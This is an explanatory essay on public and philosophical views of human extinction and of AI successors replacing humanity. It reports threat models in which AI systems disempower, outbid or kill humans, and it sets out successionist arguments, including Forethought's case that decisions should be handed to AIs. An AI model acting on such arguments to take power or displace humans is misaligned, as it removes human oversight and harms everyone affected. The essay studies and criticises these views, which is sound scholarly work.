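# What the public thinks about human extinction and about AI replacing humanity

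## What extinction and replacement mean, and why extinction might be bad

Psychologists who study attitudes to human extinction ask the public how bad it would be, how likely it is, and how much society should do to prevent it. Philosophers have debated the ethics of extinction for some time, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber knew of no earlier study of how laypeople judge its badness when they asked British and American adults moral questions about it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

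Some AI researchers now warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, while others in the technology industry think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to replace humans. The public's views on extinction are therefore relevant to a current dispute about what AI is for.

### Extinction, near-extinction and replacement

Human extinction means that no human is alive and none will ever live again. Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Writers on AI risk often discuss extinction alongside other outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but can no longer rebuild a viable civilization. It also distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence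 over civilization's course but may still live in comfort.

Replacement means that humans cease to exist and AI systems carry on civilization in their place. This could happen in at least three ways, which raise different moral questions.

The most familiar way AI could replace humanity is that AI systems, or people using them, kill everyone and the machines keep running. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live scattered across the planet in different circumstances and some would adapt, so anyone who argues that this will happen must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, as well as why a very large disaster would occur.

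Humans could also decline gradually, without violence or any AI system plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence goes away. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to give its citizens a say. At first, people might stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. Later, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs and possibly went extinct.

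*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of a gradual transition assume uninterrupted technological progress, and notes that in one of them people never challenge the AI systems that come to run society. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that resistance might fail because companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion. Whether that reason is strong enough is an open question.

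A peaceful decline does not require AI. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extrapolates a recent five-year change in the ratio of young children to adults aged 15 to 44 and projects human extinction by 2394. Extending five years of change over 369 years is more arithmetic than forecasting, but it illustrates how a species could disappear without any killing. If AI systems kept civilization going as the population shrank, the result would be replacement.

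The remaining route is transformation, in which people alter themselves until no *Homo sapiens* remain. They might do this through genetic engineering or through uploading, which means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's computations. Only uploading would lead to replacement in the sense used here, because genetically engineered descendants would not be AI. Perhaps nobody would die in the process if an upload is the same person as the original, but that is very uncertain.

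Transformation also shows that the word "human" is ambiguous. Most people take human extinction to mean that our species disappears, but the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count suitable successors as part of humanity. On their definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without human extinction. Torres's Truthdig essay *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it does so without leaving any successors. Replacement by AI is terminal extinction without final extinction. Two people could therefore sign the same petition against "human extinction" while disagreeing about whether AI should replace our species.

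### Badness, likelihood and priority

Someone can believe that extinction would be terrible and still want little done about it, because they think it is very unlikely. Surveys therefore need separate questions about how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much should be done about it.

Surveys ask how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and whether preventing it should be a priority. Schubert and colleagues asked people to rate extinction from 1, "definitely not bad", to 7, "definitely bad". *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked people to estimate the chance that humans will go extinct in the next 100 years and to say how confident they were in their estimate. Surveys also often ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, based on a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit,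 published in May 2023. Agreement is hard to interpret on its own. A person might agree because extinction seems likely, or because it seems so bad that even a small chance matters, and agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers all three questions in the United States and China. The median American in its samples put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

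Who answers also matters a great deal. Many studies use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. For example, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) used a panel called Prolific to ask 1,452 adults in Great Britain what was most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. Panels are quick and useful for finding the sorts of answers people give. But people who join panels may differ from people who don't, so a view held by 30% of a panel may be more or less common in the country as a whole. Pollsters who want a representative sample try to correct for this by drawing people at random, or by using quotas and weights to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

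*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much agreement can depend on who is surveyed. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the global-priority statement. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Among 89 people at a public event at Harvard, 93% agreed before it began. Advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also not typical of the public.

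In a randomized survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. This makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than luck would explain, the change in the question caused the difference. The method works even with an unrepresentative panel, although the effect might be larger or smaller in the general population. The experiment can't show that people would give the same answer next month.

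### Parfit's three outcomes

The comparison at the centre of this research comes from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit (1984) describes three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit considers each outcome worse than the one before and asks which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

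Schubert and colleagues turned the comparison into an experiment, lowering the 99% to 80%. They call the gap in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction the first difference, and the gap between near-extinction and extinction the second. They call extinction uniquely bad if the second difference is greater.

With a world population of 8 billion, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 1.6 billion. If only deaths matter, the first loss is four times as large as the second. The comparison changes if the people who would have lived later also count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives "at least 10^16 human lives of normal duration" as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. If the survivors of near-extinction recover, those future lives are still possible, whereas extinction prevents all of them.

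| What counts as a loss | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if near-extinction kills 80% | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Deaths, if near-extinction kills 99% | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion |
| Deaths plus 10^16 future lives, if near-extinction kills 80% | 6.4 billion | about 10 million billion |

In the last row, the second difference is about 1.6 million times the first. The exact estimate hardly matters, because if a lost future life counts as much as a death, 4.8 billion future lives, fewer than the number of people alive today, are enough to make the two differences equal. With 10^16 lives at stake, the second difference would still be larger if each life counted for only one two-millionth of a death. Carl Sagan's lower figure of 500 trillion future people, which assumes that humanity lasts 10 million years on Earth, requires a weight of roughly one hundred-thousandth.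 So the disagreement is about whether lost future lives count at all.

The assumption about recovery matters more. Suppose the survivors regain humanity's long future only with probability *p*. Near-extinction then loses (1 − *p*) × 10^16 future lives in expectation, and extinction loses the other *p* × 10^16. The immediate deaths are negligible next to these numbers, so the second difference is greater only if *p* is above one half. Someone who cares intensely about the far future but doubts that 1.6 billion survivors could rebuild might reasonably say that the first difference is greater.

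### Two views of what makes extinction bad

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, for example because it involves death and suffering. On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because it prevents things such as future lives, achievements and culture.

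The best argument for the equivalence view is that Being Extinct has no victims. People who never exist do not miss their lives, and after the last death nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last generation lived well and died of old age, it would be hard to name anyone who was wronged. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, adds that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. People do want successors who will remember them and value their work. Lenman thinks this wish is reasonable, but sees it as local and personal, and not dependent on any grand purpose for the species.

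Defenders of the equivalence view can also argue that the alternative leads to conclusions that will make many people doubt its premises. If the far future outweighs everything else, the case for helping people today depends on how much they contribute to that future. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who shares Parfit's view and concludes that, other things equal, saving lives in rich countries takes priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

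Extinction is still a serious matter on the equivalence view. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would be the worst one possible, since no other could kill more. Its victims might also suffer from knowing that nobody would come after them, which victims of smaller disasters do not.

The further-loss view draws its force from the scale of what might lie ahead. Parfit notes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began a few thousand years ago. Squeeze a billion years into a day and 5,000 years take up about 0.4 seconds. To end the story there, on this view, is to lose nearly all of it. The childless generation can serve as a test here too. Anyone who thinks that something has gone badly wrong in that case, even though everybody chose freely and nobody suffered, believes in a loss that the equivalence view leaves out. (An equivalence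 theorist may answer that the last few people would be old and lonely with no one to care for them, so that the case is less harmless than it looks. The example has to stipulate that away, and it is not clear that our intuitions go along with the stipulation.)

How bad extinction would be depends largely on whether creating happy people makes the world better. According to the total view in population ethics, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing overall, so every additional happy life counts. Philosophers with a person-affecting view reply that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The last row of the table holds if the total view is right, but on the person-affecting view the 10^16 doesn't count, which leaves 6.4 billion to compare with 1.6 billion.

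Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. The person-affecting view has a well-known difficulty explaining why, because if the child is never created, nobody exists who benefits from being spared. And if a possible person's misery counts against creating them, it seems odd that their happiness should not count in favour.

The public does not appear to have a firm view on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. People who agreed more were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

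One can reach Parfit's ranking without the total view. Parfit expected support from two very different groups. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. They think the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come and that extinction would prevent them. Their reasoning does not fit in the table, since there is no obvious rate at which to exchange lost achievements for deaths. But a further-loss theorist needs only one of two claims, that happy lives add value or that humanity has a value beyond the welfare of its members, while an equivalence theorist has to reject both.

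### What "humanity" is

If humanity has value of its own, it helps to know what humanity is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary definition, all living human beings taken together, and tests it on three cases.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, so the species lives on without complex language, art or science. In Hell on Earth, every human being leads a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three scenarios, but Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say humanity was over, or at least that whatever made it worth preserving was gone.

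This suggests defining humanity by the ability to reason, make culture and flourish. But by that definition, humanity could continue without any humans, because uploads or conscious AI systems might do all of these things, perhaps with longer lives and no physical pain. Bostrom accepts this implication and defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, would also extend the word to any new moral agents that humans give rise to.

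Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species thinks and creates, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. On this account, a world of brilliant machines without people is no better than extinction.

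If the definition of extinction included the loss of flourishing, billions of miserable people would count as extinct, which is surely not what survey respondents picture when they read the word. It seems cleaner to define extinction biologically and treat the three cases as evidence about what people value in human survival.

The idea that humanity has value in itself also has critics. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against views that add the value of humanity's existence to the value of future people's welfare. Finneron-Burns acknowledges that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. For example, cutting carbon emissions steeply enough to protect the species might make many living people worse off, and she is unsure whether any value humanity has could outweigh real suffering among its members.

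### Pro-extinctionist views

Some people, called pro-extinctionists, think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. A line plotting how bad a catastrophe is would rise as more people died. On the equivalence view, it would level off when the last person died. On Parfit's view it would jump at that point, and on the pro-extinctionist view it would fall. Most pro-extinctionists agree that the deaths leading up to extinction would be terrible, and many would accept extinction only if it were voluntary.

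David Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism (the view that it is wrong to have children), argues from an asymmetry. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no drawback. This should worry equivalence theorists, who already deny that the absence of future happiness is a loss. To explain why one shouldn't create a child who would only suffer, they might also grant that the absence of future misery is a gain, but then they come close to accepting Benatar's conclusion.

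Other pro-extinctionists point to the damage humans do to the rest of nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere. Like Benatar, it rejects violence. Efilists oppose all life because of the suffering in it, and some of them do not reject violence, but Truthdig puts their number at perhaps a few hundred.

All of these groups want final extinction, with no successors. A Truthdig essay also applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to technologists who would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if worthy AI systems or other posthumans took its place, a position known as successionism. The label fits if "human" means our species, but most of these technologists would reject it because they use "human" more broadly. The essay counts people as pro-extinctionists in practice even if they are only indifferent to the species'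 survival once successors exist. It argues that successors would have no reason to spend resources on keeping humans around. This argument depends on a prediction about how successors would behave. Someone who expects them to leave room for humans can be indifferent to the species' survival, or even enthusiastic about AI successors, without wanting humans to die out.

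## The case for accepting AI successors

Most of what successionists say in favour of AI successors fits into a short argument:

1. The world is valuable because there are minds in it, and because of what those minds experience or achieve.
2. The material that makes up a mind doesn't matter. A mind that runs on silicon counts for as much as the same mind running on neurons.
3. AI systems could have as much of what is valuable in human minds as humans have, or a great deal more.
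4. So if AI systems carried on civilization in humanity's place, the world need not be worse for it, and could be better.

The last line contains a weaker and a stronger conclusion, and what each requires depends on why one thinks extinction is bad. On the equivalence view, a peaceful replacement would not be bad even if the machines had no minds. On the further-loss view, AI successors make up for what extinction prevents only if their lives or achievements have value, which requires all three premises. The stronger conclusion, that replacement would be an improvement, requires a strong version of the third premise and the assumption that adding good lives or great achievements makes the world better. People with a person-affecting view reject that assumption about lives.

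Even then, it does not follow that anyone ought to bring the improvement about. A successionist also needs a premise about what living people owe to the future.

### Mind children

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, whose title describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) drew a loose parallel between robots and the evolution of animals. He compared the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He expected machines with the senses and movement of reptiles within the decade, and robots that learn like mammals within fifty years. The parallel is relevant to the third premise because it gives a reason to think machines will go through the same stages as animals, but much faster.

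In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) argued that people could overcome ageing by gradually turning themselves into machines. Natural selection favours genes that help animals reproduce early, so bodies wear out, and centuries of better medicine have not moved the maximum human lifespan much beyond 115 years. Surgeons can replace failing organs, but a patient given a new brain would lose the knowledge that makes them who they are. Minsky thought engineers could eventually replace the brain part by part instead, copying just enough of what each part does to preserve its effects on the others.

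This relies heavily on the second premise. Minsky dismissed philosophers who think machines must lack some vital ingredient, such as sentience or a soul. He thought that in all their proofs they assumed what they were trying to prove, namely "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". For the third premise, he cited memory experiments which suggest that someone who studied for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Artificial minds might think a million times faster than people, so half a minute would feel like a year.

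Minsky wrote that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He rejected the question of whether machines will replace us because he saw no point in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

However, the word "children" covers two very different events. In one, a person gradually turns into a machine and, if Minsky is right about identity, survives. In the other, people build new minds and then die. The image is comforting because few parents think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them. But someone who would happily have their own brain repaired with chips might feel nothing for a machine that a company built from scratch.

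One can also want artificial children without wanting them to replace anyone. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns the "collective afterlife", meaning the humanlike lives that continue after our own deaths. His argument doesn't require humans to stop having biological children.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

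Moravec and Minsky mostly describe a future and invite readers to welcome it. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should deliberately cause its own extinction.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for relationships. Shiller also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave humans. Evolution selected for survival and not for wellbeing, so people age, want things they can't have, and treat each other cruelly.

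The missing premise about what we owe the future is Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, if we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.

The last clause deals with a well-known problem. Suppose a country uses up its resources and leaves a damaged world behind. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a century later the population consists of different people than it otherwise would have. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. Yet most people think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because the country chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more, not because it made any particular person worse off. Declining to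 create a much better future then looks wrong for the same reason.

He also argues that benefits to future generations must count as well as harms. Nearly every large policy will do some good and some harm in the far future, and if only the harms counted, we would have to reject policies that do far more good than harm.

Shiller then compares artificial minds with human children. The ethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents who can choose between possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to limit this choice to biological children if an artificial child would have a better life. Land, energy and materials are also limited, and artificial beings could get more wellbeing out of them. Shiller concludes that once we can design beings who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should let the human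 species die out and devote the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or it could shrink gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he does not say that people who kept having children would be doing wrong.

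Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make lives better, and that humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks that starting afresh would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He expects that artificial beings could be far more varied than people are, but allows that a token number of humans might live on in small communities.

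That concession is important, though it comes at the end of the paper. If a few communities of humans survive, there is no extinction, and the proposal becomes one for a much smaller human population alongside a large artificial one. The argument for leaving no humans at all depends on resources being so scarce that even a small human population would be a significant waste. That is at least arguable on a crowded Earth, but if AI civilization had access to the energy and materials of other planets, keeping some humans would take almost none of its resources.

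Shiller's argument also requires that the sacrifice we make be comparatively small. He finds no strong justification for the wish that there should always be humans, and likens it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But an unjustified wish can still be painful to give up. If most people would be miserable at the thought that their generation was among the last, the sacrifice might be too large, so public opinion affects whether the argument succeeds. Shiller could answer that an endless series of better lives would outweigh one period of grief. This is true only if the benefits really are that much larger than the harm, and nobody has measured the grief.

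In a footnote, Shiller finds it about equally plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures. He accepts that some readers will find the paper's conclusion absurd and take that as a reason to reject its assumptions. He says they could reject the argument by denying that we can create artificial minds (or know that we have), finding something irreplaceable in human value, or holding that we owe little to future generations. He considers the first objection very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could know, but warns that it leaves the moral question open in case the science changes.

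### Sutton, Page and Faggella

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is probably the most eminent AI researcher to defend succession in public. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

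All four parts concern how likely succession is, not whether it would be good. People can dread something they think is inevitable, as many do with death. The conclusion also doesn't imply that humanity would be replaced, since humans might lose their power and still exist, and Sutton counts AI-enhanced humans among the possible successors.

Sutton also welcomes the change as a new stage in the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed entities. Living things replicate without understanding how they work, he says, but people will understand the intelligence they design and can therefore improve it deliberately. He thinks humans should be proud of starting this, and suggests we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as something alien and horrifying. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk, he urges people to embrace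 AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Landymore, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton thinks it "would be OK" if humans gave way, provided they were really holding the universe back.

In this version of the first premise, value comes less from happiness than from intelligence, understanding and being interesting. Sutton doesn't say how to tell whether humans are holding the universe back.

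Patel accepted all four parts but doubted that kinship is much of a reason to accept AI successors. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested trying to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone agrees on, but he did agree that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since people could consent to it but couldn't prevent it by refusing.

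Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly turned the second premise into an accusation. In *Life 3.0*, which Landymore cites through the *Journal*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that Page accused Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species, on the model of racism. One guest's memory of a party over a decade ago is weak evidence of what Page believes now, but many successionists do see their opponents as speciesist.

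The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has done the most to organise this view. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", in the words of a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. According to Vox, he told an audience in New York that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as a torch that carries this flame, but perhaps not the best one. He argued that if AI could carry it further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should consider letting it.

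Faggella's argument depends most on the third premise, because a powerful AI that felt nothing would let the flame go out. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets the same condition in an interview for Faggella's podcast titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

The definition of a worthy successor concerns who makes the important decisions. People could leave those decisions to AI systems and still expect humans to live comfortably under them. In a 2026 essay, the research organisation Forethought makes a case of this milder kind, which readers can accept without agreeing that humanity should end. It argues for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and revise their values. It claims that these AIs would decide better than people do, and that locking in current human values would probably forfeit almost all possible value.

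### AI successors as a last resort

Some people would want AI successors only if humanity were doomed anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But they think that if we faced a slow disaster we could see coming but couldn't stop, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, we should build successors to save at least part of what would otherwise disappear.

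Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a humanoid robot to replace her sick daughter by learning to imitate her. Real successors might similarly learn an individual's memories, character and habits from stories, pictures and sounds. Since nobody could make billions of them, someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm decide.

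This is far from Shiller's position. AI successors are worth having as a last resort if a future with them is better than an empty world. They are worth choosing over humanity only if that future is better than a continued human one by enough to make up for the harm of the transition. *Why I am not a successionist* makes the same distinction. It agrees that a worthy successor is worth attempting if extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better".

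In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler replies to Lavazza and Vilaça and calls their proposal a kind of insurance policy. His first worry is that the effort would be better put into preventing extinction. An illustrative calculation supports him. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, a human future has value *H*, successors would be worth half that, and none are ready yet. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 0.01*H*. Raising the chance that successors are ready by one point is worth only 0.0005*H*, because they would be needed in just one case in ten and are worth half as much. Raising readiness by a point would therefore have to be twenty times as easy as cutting the risk by a point to be equally worthwhile. If extinction became certain, prevention would be worthless and preparing successors would be the better use of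 effort, but by then it might be too late to start.

Erler also asks what happens if AI itself causes the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might defeat a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that if we had friendly AI systems capable of that, we would expect them to prevent human extinction too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system might count as a successor of sorts, since humans made and taught it. Erler finds this unlikely, because people would have designed the system as a tool, and he sees little reason to expect a tool that had pursued its goal perversely to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

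Their deepest disagreement is over the first premise. Lavazza and Vilaça think that successors would have some value even if they felt nothing. Such machines might treat each other well, and they might restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards something like us. Erler doubts that much value would remain. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life like a sleepwalker's, unaware of anything, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano brilliantly. He also imagines a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpass all previous achievements in every field, but nobody is there to notice.

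The sleepwalker example is persuasive about experience, but it doesn't address the argument about restarting life. If unconscious machines had even a small chance of bringing conscious beings back, they would be worth something as a means. That is a much more modest reason to build them than that they would carry on our value themselves. Erler recommends a change to the proposal: if we want successors as insurance, we should work out how to make conscious ones.

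### Does the case for delaying AI depend on favouring humans?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, uses the second premise against people who want to slow AI down. Barnett targets an argument common among longtermists, who think that protecting the far future is a top moral priority. According to this argument, an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay of some years would lose only a tiny fraction of it. Delaying advanced AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, so delay is worth it even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

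Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind, whereas AI systems that killed or disempowered everyone might go on to fill the universe with thinking beings. Parfit thought extinction was far worse than near-extinction because it prevents so many future lives. If AI successors live those lives instead, and their lives count equally, the difference shrinks to the deaths of the people who would have survived near-extinction. That is about 80 million people if near-extinction kills 99%, as in Parfit's example, or 1.6 billion if it kills 80%. Barnett agrees that killing everyone alive would be a terrible crime. But he concludes that longtermists who consider an AI takeover as bad as the asteroid must value the human species for its own sake, which he thinks an impartial utilitarian should not do.

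He points out that each generation of humans replaces the last, and we don't call that a catastrophe. He suggests that critics who say AI would not share "our values" try substituting "North American values" and see how the argument sounds.

A utilitarian could still object that AI systems would not be conscious, that they would create vast suffering, or that humans are more likely to use the future well. Barnett accepts that any of these claims would restore the case for delay, but he objects that longtermists seldom argue for them and that many favour theories of mind on which AI would probably be conscious. Without such an argument, he thinks the main question is whether living people should accept the risk. AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, so some of them would die because of a delay. He thinks acceleration makes more sense for people who put the risk of extinction below about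 15%, and that delay is rational for those who put it very high.

Critics answer that Barnett has shifted the burden of proof. They say we know what humans are like but have little idea whether the lives of AI systems would be worth anything. Barnett replies that an AI civilization might also be far better than ours, and that the right response to this uncertainty is to suspend judgment.

But not knowing which future would be better is a reason to wait. People who keep control can still hand it over in fifty years if AI systems turn out to have wonderful lives, but extinction can't be reversed. Longtermists think a fifty-year delay loses almost no value, so an impartial utilitarian can favour delay without caring about the human species at all. This assumes that humanity would use the time to find out which future is better, and would be willing to act on the answer. Barnett's remaining argument,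 that living people would die waiting for cures, is serious, but it is about the present generation and does little to show that longtermists are inconsistent.

Other opponents of succession simply accept the charge and defend human partiality openly.

### Transformation or displacement

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres argues that the word "successionism" hides a larger group. AI successionists want to build new beings that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want humans to turn themselves into something else by merging with machines or uploading their minds. A journalist who looks only for successionists will miss this second group, although *Homo sapiens* might vanish under either plan.

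Torres gives Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as an example. Altman has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains so they can be digitized later. Another example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

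Torres is right about the label. Minsky wanted people to replace their own brains, and the successors Sutton considers inevitable may be augmented humans. Counting only people who want unrelated machines to take over would therefore leave out much of the tradition that produced the term "mind children".

The further claim that people who want humans transformed are pro-extinctionists is weaker. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans, from a replacement view, and argues that coexistence is implausible. Like the similar argument about AI successors, this argument depends on a prediction that posthumans would not keep humans around. People who want to upload their own minds can reject that prediction. Amodei's remark describes a possibility that Amodei also says carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public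 that our species should die out.

### How many people hold the view

Nobody knows how common successionism is. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a founding figure of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people think we should "get out of the way", but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but this is one person's impression.

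WIRED reported that about 100 guests attended one of Faggella's events in San Francisco in 2025. A Vox reporter attended an invitation-only one at the New York Academy of Sciences that September, where the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

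Opinions varied even among the guests. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher at a major AI company was content for nobody to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. Others were transhumanists, who want to upgrade humanity and keep some version of it going. Not everyone accepted the word "successionist". Vox concludes that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are interested enough to attend, but not how many of them agree, let alone what their colleagues think.

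Online support is even harder to interpret. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is a short version of the second premise. Well-known investors have praised the movement or put its name in their social media profiles, but some of them may mean only that they dislike regulation.

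The closest thing to survey evidence comes from effective altruists, a community that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and includes many people who work on AI risk. In two successive years, the Effective Altruism Survey included a question on whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. In the second year, about 47% of respondents disagreed and 22% agreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. The most highly engaged members split almost evenly.

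The respondents most concerned about AI risk were also more inclined than the rest to think the future's value lies in nonhuman minds, which complicates Barnett's diagnosis. Their worry about an AI takeover can't just be that the beings in charge would not be biological. The survey question was not about replacement, though, and someone could expect trillions of happy digital minds and also expect humans to flourish beside them.

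*Why I am not a successionist* goes further and suggests that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. This is also an impression. AI researchers have been surveyed on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but apparently not on whether replacement by AI would be acceptable.

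## The case for keeping the future human

Some opponents of replacement would refuse any AI successor, however good. Others could accept a good successor in principle but doubt that we would get one, or object that nobody has asked the people it would replace. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

### Partiality towards humans

Nina Panickssery, who often argues against successionism online, agrees with its supporters that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could satisfy. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She would not kill or sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists deny that this sort of preference counts at all.

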